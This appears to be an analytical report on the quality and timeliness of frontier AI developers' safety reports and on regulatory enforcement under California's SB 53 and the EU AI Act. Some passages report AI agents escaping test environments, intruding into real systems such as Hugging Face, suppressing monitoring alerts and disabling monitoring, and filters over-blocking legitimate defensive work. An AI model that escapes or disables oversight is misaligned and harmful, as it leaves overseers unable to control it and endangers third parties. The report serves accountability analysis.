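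A middling total score on the Transparency Index can indicate little about how a company addresses misuse. DeepSeek scored in the same range as Anthropic and OpenAI, but it had no published safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Both assessments also leave out newer models. Wan and colleagues scored models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and three months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. A company's grade therefore doesn't show whether it has published a report on its current model, or how good that report is.

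### How well three reports described their tests

The STREAM scoring is much narrower, but it deals directly with misuse. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The three researchers who scored them had also helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately before all three settled their disagreements, but only one first scored the Gemini report. They then sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections.

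| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

A report that combined the best practice on each criterion from these three reports would have met 8 of the 23 criteria in full and another 8 in part. None of the three met the remaining seven, even in part. These include giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating which results would have changed the conclusion.

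Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. In the o3 report, OpenAI gave scores on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 percent, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

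OpenAI could have warned readers of the o3 report that an easier format might hide a difference between two strong models. It couldn't have told them that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method only after the report came out. OpenAI clearly explained its changes to the format of another test, so it evidently saw the value of this kind of note.

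Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When the researchers added human expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but it is still much more useful than a comparison with earlier Gemini models alone. Unlike the other two companies, Google labeled its confidence intervals on the virology test.

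Anthropic's report on Opus 4 referred to a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts that anyone could look up or for a plan that only a specialist could write.

Three reports from one spring can't represent the industry, and the researchers chose companies that were already ahead in reporting. They also expect reporting to have improved, and in some respects it has. Anthropic disclosed the token budget for Mythos 5.1, a kind of elicitation detail that was scarce in 2025. But its June 2026 card still didn't state which combination of results would have put Mythos 5 over the CB-2 threshold.

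Wan and colleagues similarly found that the 13 companies they studied run many evaluations but give outsiders too little detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. NIST recommends avoiding this overlap and measuring it.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, found 81.3 percent. With this many vulnerabilities, the sampling error on each figure is less than two percentage points. But the training data may describe some of these vulnerabilities, so a model could partly be remembering them. A separate score for vulnerabilities published after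 the training data ends would tell readers much more about the danger to software with undiscovered flaws.

### Good examples and gaps on NIST's list

These assessments show which items companies tend to neglect and, together with the developers' own documents, give examples of better reporting. However, none of them measures reports against NIST's Practice 7.1, and their totals don't show how each of the seven companies in the first table would do on every item.

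| NIST item | Good example | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Anthropic put unfavourable results for Opus 5.5 in its summary | Google named tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results |
| Tests after release | Anthropic sampled real sessions to see how often its filters block defensive work | Its figures for Fable 5.2 cover three of its own products |
| Safeguards by channel | Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 through the API and in the app | Its June card left exceptions unnamed |
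| Training data | IBM got all 34 points for resources | Mistral got none; Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI got at most three each |
| Advice to companies that build on the model | IBM got 33 of 36 points for use, some of them for such advice | The lowest scorer got 7 of 36 |
| Internal decisions | Anthropic names the official who decides | It is unclear who at Google DeepMind can stop a release |
| Planned improvements | Anthropic said it was working to reduce false alarms | The summary gives no date |

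Developers probably cover pre-release tests better than anything else in their reports, but the quality varies. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complains that Google's overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests often mentions a test without giving the result. He found several such cases in Anthropic's 150-page card too. In *GPT 5.5*, he calls OpenAI's card stingy after reading two from Anthropic. These are one reader's impressions of older reports. Length is a poor measure of quality, since a two-page table of results with baselines would be more useful than a long account of a test that omits the result.

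Anthropic discloses in the opening summary of the Opus 5.5 card that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a test of agents working on code and computers. It says it ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In longer conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Many people read only the summary of a long report, so putting bad news there helps them.

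The summary is less helpful about outside checks. Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion about automated AI research, but not in the paragraph on chemical and biological weapons. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators but doesn't say what each tested. A reader could easily assume that a respected evaluator named there had examined the misuse risk.

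The most recent post-release figures are about false alarms. Help Net Security reports that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. If these two fields accounted for all the blocks, cybersecurity made up about three-quarters of them in Fable 5.1 and two-thirds in Fable 5.2.

These percentages don't measure how many of the blocks were mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes the 55 percent as a reduction in "unnecessary" blocks, while Help Net Security describes it as a reduction in all blocks. Blocks would also fall if the filter missed more attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, and it could support this by publishing both versions' miss rates on the same set of attacks alongside the block figures.

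OpenAI publishes reports on malicious users it has caught, which the Future of Life Institute counts among the company's strengths. The reports are useful evidence of misuse after a model's release, but they don't replace repeated tests of the model because they cover only the misuse OpenAI noticed.

**Safeguards by channel.** Anthropic's figures on Fable 5.2 come from three of its own products: the claude.ai app, Claude Code and Cowork. But people can also reach the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the model's fast mode is available on Google's cloud in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. A table in the card with a row for each channel could show readers whether the same filters run in both forms and who reviews what they flag.

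**Training data.** Companies leave out training data more than anything else on the list. IBM must have earned all 34 points for resources in the Transparency Index, because its total of 95 equals the sum of the highest scores in the three parts (34, 28 and 33). Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each got three points or fewer for resources. IBM's score still doesn't amount to full disclosure, because the 34 points cover energy use and the company's organisation chart as well as data, and Wan and colleagues also award points when a developer says that a supplier has the information.

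To assess the risk of misuse, readers mainly need to know what the developer filtered out of its data. Three of the indicators cover how a company processes its data and why. A company with three points could have earned them all on these indicators, and so told readers most of what NIST wants. Mistral scored no points, so it can't have given readers that information.

Companies differ in how much they disclose about internal decisions. Readers can find out who makes the final decision at Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. It also criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. This criticism concerns OpenAI's process rather than its reporting,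 since readers know that the group can be overruled.

Anthropic gives one good example of a planned improvement that readers can follow up. In the September card, it explains that it has set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks of Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce false alarms. In November, Anthropic reported a fall in blocks, which suggests progress, though this was on Fable, not Opus. A target and a date would have made the plan easier to check.

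### One assessment in seven documents

In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic uses a comparison with Mythos 5.1 to explain why Opus 5.5 doesn't reach the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The two models differ only modestly, and Opus 5.5 didn't improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The summary doesn't name these weaknesses; the full original assessment of them is in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

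A reader of the Opus 5.5 card may need seven documents in all, counting the card itself. Opus 5.5 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the reader may also need the June card. Its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, which has its own card. The Responsible Scaling Policy defines the thresholds, the August Risk Report covers the company's models together, and the Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal requirements.

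A determined reader can put most of this together. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, links directly to the Risk Report and the compliance framework. It is reasonable not to reprint the same policy in every card, but each comparison relies on an earlier judgement. A reader who disagrees with the assessment of Mythos 5.1 has to work out how much of the case for Opus 5.5 depends on it. Some of the Risk Report is also redacted, so the public cannot see all of the reasoning.

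The chain gets longer with each release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another pair on 9 November, again one model with two levels of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that he has reviewed so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what is new. If a specialist who reads every card does that, few customers will check whether an older statement still applies.

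Publicity can also contain evidence relevant to risk. Business Today reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. The claim is presented as a scientific achievement, but readers assessing biological misuse would also want to know about it, and about how well experts and existing software do on the same task. Help Net Security reports an unnamed security firm's claim that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. This is evidence of marginal risk as well as product quality, but it would be stronger if the article named the firm and gave the number of bugs.

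OpenAI also spreads its information over several documents, including Astra's system card, a safety overview, a governance framework and the reports on malicious users. According to a headline in Business Today, another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, can find and exploit security flaws, so anyone assessing the cyber risk from OpenAI's products now has to consider more than Astra.

Wan and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of search is hard. They had both people and an AI agent look for public information on the six companies that didn't submit reports. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found material that the agent had missed on eight. The agent did best on questions about a model's use, where the answers tend to be scattered over many pages. An ordinary customer has little chance of finding everything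 if a team of experts overlooked this much after weeks of work. A developer could solve most of the problem with a single page for each model that lists the current documents and the parts of older ones that still apply.

### Do the explanations for the gaps hold up?

Security is the most serious explanation for these gaps, but it covers only some of them. It may well explain why none of the three reports scored against STREAM included a sample question. But a developer can black out the dangerous part of a question, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Under STREAM, a developer can also have an independent party confirm sensitive elicitation details instead of publishing them. Security can't explain why a report would leave out an expert score that is already public in the benchmark's paper.

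Developers may also worry that future models will train on any questions they publish, which would spoil the test. That is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but a single sample question poses much less risk.

The commercial explanation is strongest for training data and for elicitation methods that took a lot of work to develop. IBM's example shows that a large company can disclose much more about its resources, but it doesn't show that a company competing to build the most capable model could do so without greater commercial harm. Wan and colleagues suggest another reason for leaving details out. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle of the index. These companies seem to want to avoid an embarrassing rank but to gain little from a high one. This explanation is speculative,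 but it would account for the omission of details that no rival could profit from, such as the size of a test.

The pattern of scores doesn't fit another argument a developer might make, that its model is too weak to need a detailed report. Wan and colleagues included xAI because of its position at the technical frontier, and it tied for last place. A weak model can justify fewer tests, and a short report is enough if it shows the weakness with a few well-described results.

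Developers also have a reason for not saying in advance which results would worry them. They prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and a fixed rule could force a bad decision if a test turns out to be flawed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* proposes a compromise, in which the developer publishes which results would suggest a substantially higher risk but doesn't bind itself to act on them. This seems right, because readers could then ask why a developer that got those results still concluded that the risk was low, and the developer could justify its conclusion if it had good reasons. The Future of Life Institute goes further, calling for measurable thresholds that someone outside the company can enforce.

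Seven companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, declined to take part in the Transparency Index, and two more didn't reply. Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons without naming the companies that gave them. One company said that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for businesses that sell mainly to other businesses. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

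Another company said its team was too busy. This may be an honest reason, since answering 100 questions in four to six weeks is a lot of work, especially for a small firm. It is a less convincing reason for leaving out details of tests the company has already run, because the people who ran them know how many questions each test had and how they set up the model. They can also copy the format of the example write-ups that McCaslin and colleagues published with STREAM.

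## Whether reports have appeared and been revised on time

Timeliness is easier to measure than completeness, because it mostly requires comparing two dates. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a report. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have usually published a report on launch day, and most disputes have been about updates between launches and about promises in the companies' own safety frameworks.

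### Three disputes from 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, the company said it had tested the model but hadn't published a card because the release was experimental. That is a poor reason for waiting, since a malicious user can get the same help from a model whether or not its developer calls it experimental.

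OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it wouldn't publish a separate system card because the model wasn't at the frontier. This explanation is more reasonable, because OpenAI released o3, a stronger model, with a card two days later, so GPT-4.1 probably added little risk. But readers had to take OpenAI's word for that, when a page of test results would have been enough to support it.

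xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. The company doesn't seem to have explained the delay publicly, although one of its advisers said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 was among the most capable models of its time, so xAI couldn't have used OpenAI's explanation.

California's law wasn't yet in force, and the EU's duties began only in August 2025. The critics could therefore accuse the companies of breaking voluntary pledges, but not these laws.

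### The record for 2026

In the table, a model's release date is the first day outside customers could use it for their own work. Previews and restricted releases count, but access for testers alone doesn't. Mythos 5's release date is therefore 9 June, even though only vetted partners could use it. A dash means no dated revision is known.

| Release | Available from | First report | Days between | Latest dated revision |
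|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 5 February | 0 | — |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 12 February | None of its own | No report | No report |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 19 February | About 19 February | 0 | — |
| Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 June | 0 | 25 June |
| Anthropic Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 July | 0 | — |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 3 September | 0 | 29 September |

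The table includes only developers with a reliable date for both the release and the report, so it leaves out Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Their absence isn't evidence that they published nothing. OpenAI published separate cards for the June preview of GPT-5.6 and the full model in July, which avoids the problem Google had with its experimental release.

The one clear gap in reporting is Google's update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on a problem. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it from the point of view of the Midas Project, which questioned Google about the update. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase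 in performance".

A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update, and that people had used the new model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

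The inference is plausible but unproven. A model can also score much higher when it has more computing power for each question, so the jump doesn't show that Google had changed the weights. But this is a weak defense for Google, because its promise depends on performance, which had clearly risen. If Google did run further evaluations, it could have published a short summary of them on 12 February.

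xAI's record after Grok 4 is mixed. According to Gallagher, the company published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The company explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. At least xAI published the score, so outsiders could see the conflict with its own rule.

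### What companies changed after release

Anthropic and OpenAI put dated lists of changes at the front of their main 2026 cards. Many entries are small. Anthropic revised the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after launch, mostly to fix labels and spelling. In the same revision, it described a change to one of the model's safeguards, which now passes certain requests about building AI models to an older Claude model.

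On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary's description of alignment risk, the risk from the model's own unwanted behaviour, from "low" to "very low". The body of the card already had "very low". For 16 days, anyone who read only the summary would have thought Anthropic rated the risk higher than it did.

The list of changes in Fable 5's card omits a much larger event. As of 22 July, it mentioned neither the bypass that led to the suspension of both models in June nor the filter that Anthropic added afterwards. Anthropic had explained both in a separate post. It also put the dates of the suspension into the standing instructions for Opus 5, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Users could therefore get information about the suspension from Opus 5 that was missing from the list.

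By 20 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had six listed changes. Three of them added or corrected results:

- OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set up the original runs wrongly.
- It added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- It updated some tests of the model's own behaviour and added Astra's results on the new versions.

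OpenAI also rewrote parts of its interpretation. On 9 September it added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't mean the model is reliable in every setting. It removed a chart it thought confusing and added examples of the model reasoning about how it would be graded. The last change was the appendix on always-on agents. None of the six entries describes a change to Astra's own jailbreak or cyber results.

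These lists are useful, but readers can't reconstruct the earlier card from them. The HealthBench entry doesn't give the old scores, and the current version doesn't reproduce the removed chart. Developers could fix this by keeping every dated version online. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A reader who compares two cards could therefore mistake an update to the old model for a difference in testing.

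### After the intrusions of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions by its models on 30 July. No malicious user directed these incidents, but they are relevant to misuse because they showed what the models could do against real targets and how well the companies could monitor their models.

A revision changes the document that a customer consults, or at least adds a dated note to it. A blog post or incident report can contain far more detail, but it leaves the old assessment online unchanged. Most of the companies' response consisted of such posts and reports. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who pointed to detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. Those reports were worth publishing, but a customer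 who opened an older model's card would also have needed a link to them.

Anthropic discussed the incidents in its next scheduled report and its next release document. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the August Risk Report and to "increased uncertainty" after the incident disclosures. Anthropic had published its Opus 5 card on 24 July, six days before it disclosed the incidents. That card supported the company's view of Opus 5 partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic could have added a dated note to the card in August to tell Opus 5 customers that it had become less sure.

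OpenAI addressed the Hugging Face incident in Astra's card from the start, describing stricter isolation for tests, encryption of the model's files and monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools. On 9 September it clarified how one of its behavioural tests related to the incident. In early October, according to the state's account in the Associated Press report, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. As of 20 October, the card had not been changed since 29 September. The disclosure may have concerned other systems, but even then a sentence saying so would have been worth adding, because monitoring is one of Astra's main safeguards.

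### The Midas Project's two allegations

The Midas Project made its first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as the company's first with High cyber capability, although OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that it reached that level. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards, breaking a promise that SB 53 makes binding.

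OpenAI argued in its defence that the safeguards applied only to more autonomous models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, adds that the company had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work alone and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was unambiguous.

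A court could decide what the framework meant by reading it. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, the case depends on how independently the model could work, and a court would have to examine the tests to decide that. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any outcome.

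The second allegation, made in September, concerns missing risk tiers. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is to assess each new model on the EU Code's four compulsory risks and assign it a risk tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contain no such tiers. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations. It also objects that the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI used for these models, has no assessment for loss of control.

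OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. That is a weak answer if the newer document also contains promises, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework. A better defence would be that OpenAI promised to assign tiers, not to print them in every card. The cards don't show whether it assigned the missing tiers, but the attorney general could find out by asking for the internal records.

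### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that fifteen other states also asked OpenAI for information about the break-in.

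Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its title page doesn't cite SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as tightly controlled and constantly supervised. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The lawsuit concerns the company's conduct during testing more than any published report.

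The state also complains about disclosure. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details. The state says it received only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

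The choice of laws seems sensible because SB 53 focuses on a published framework and on catastrophic harm, while the older laws cover misleading business statements and dangers to the public in general. The older laws also let the state ask for more than a fine. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices. A safety claim in a transparency report could become evidence in such a case even if SB 53 doesn't cover the harm.

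### The European Commission's requests

The Commission used its new investigatory powers within a month of getting them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One set covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

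In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies it had questioned, and that it had asked about the incidents with their agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the companies had told the Commission about the problem in private briefings before they told the public.

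Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during tests but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge this interpretation, because it isn't obvious that a model that breaks out of a test has been put on sale. This dispute matters less for ordinary misuse, which mostly involves models that people can already buy or download.

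### The penalties

| Law | Maximum penalty | Known use by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No announced case |
| California unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Civil penalties, court-ordered changes and loss of profits | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |

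The EU's maximum is far higher for a large company. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under SB 53, the maximum depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI could owe up to $3 million if each of the three releases without risk tiers were one violation, or up to $12 million if the four tiers missing from each release were counted separately. Gallagher argues that fines of this size won't deter a company valued at $730 billion. That seems right if the fine is the only consequence, but a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could also drive away customers.

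### What a regulator can check

A regulator can usually tell that a report is missing by comparing the launch date with the company's website. Deep Think is an exception, because whether a report was missing depends on which model the product used. Google's internal records would quickly show which model that was, but outsiders had only test scores and a later launch as evidence.

To prove that a statement is false, the regulator needs something to compare it with. Sometimes the same document provides this, as with the two descriptions of alignment risk in Anthropic's June card. More often the evidence has to come from a whistleblower, a researcher or a victim. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company that doesn't know about a failure will leave it out of even an honest report, and the regulator won't discover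 the omission by reading that report.

The wording of a promise determines how easily a regulator can prove it was broken. xAI's 50 percent limit was easy to compare with a published score of 71.9, even though the company claimed an exception. A promise that depends on "long-range autonomy" is much harder to enforce if the developer has no settled way to measure such autonomy.

No regulator can tell from a report's text alone whether a developer ran its tests properly. OpenAI's wrong HealthBench scores stood for 19 days before the company corrected them. On 25 June, Anthropic admitted that it had produced its published scores for an engineering test before making a grading change that it had described. Both companies found and disclosed their own mistakes, and neither test concerned misuse. But the same kind of mistake in a biology test could make a dangerous model look safe, and an outsider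 would need the settings, records of the runs or access to the model to find it.

The EU has stronger powers than California. Mondaq explains that the AI Office can demand documentation and, if that is insufficient, run its own evaluation of a model. But in May 2026, European authorities still had no hands-on access to the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to one cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement. California can issue subpoenas, but its dispute with OpenAI shows that a company may still send less than the state wants. The state's attorney general also plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, which should help the office interpret test records.

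Even full access can't make up for a framework that commits a company to very little. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for meeting SB 53 with a separate compliance framework, which defines risk tiers without binding safeguards, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic followed the compliance framework and learn almost nothing about the risk. The policy writer Dean Ball sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the right tests. That is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring each company to state its limits precisely enough that others can tell when it has crossed them.
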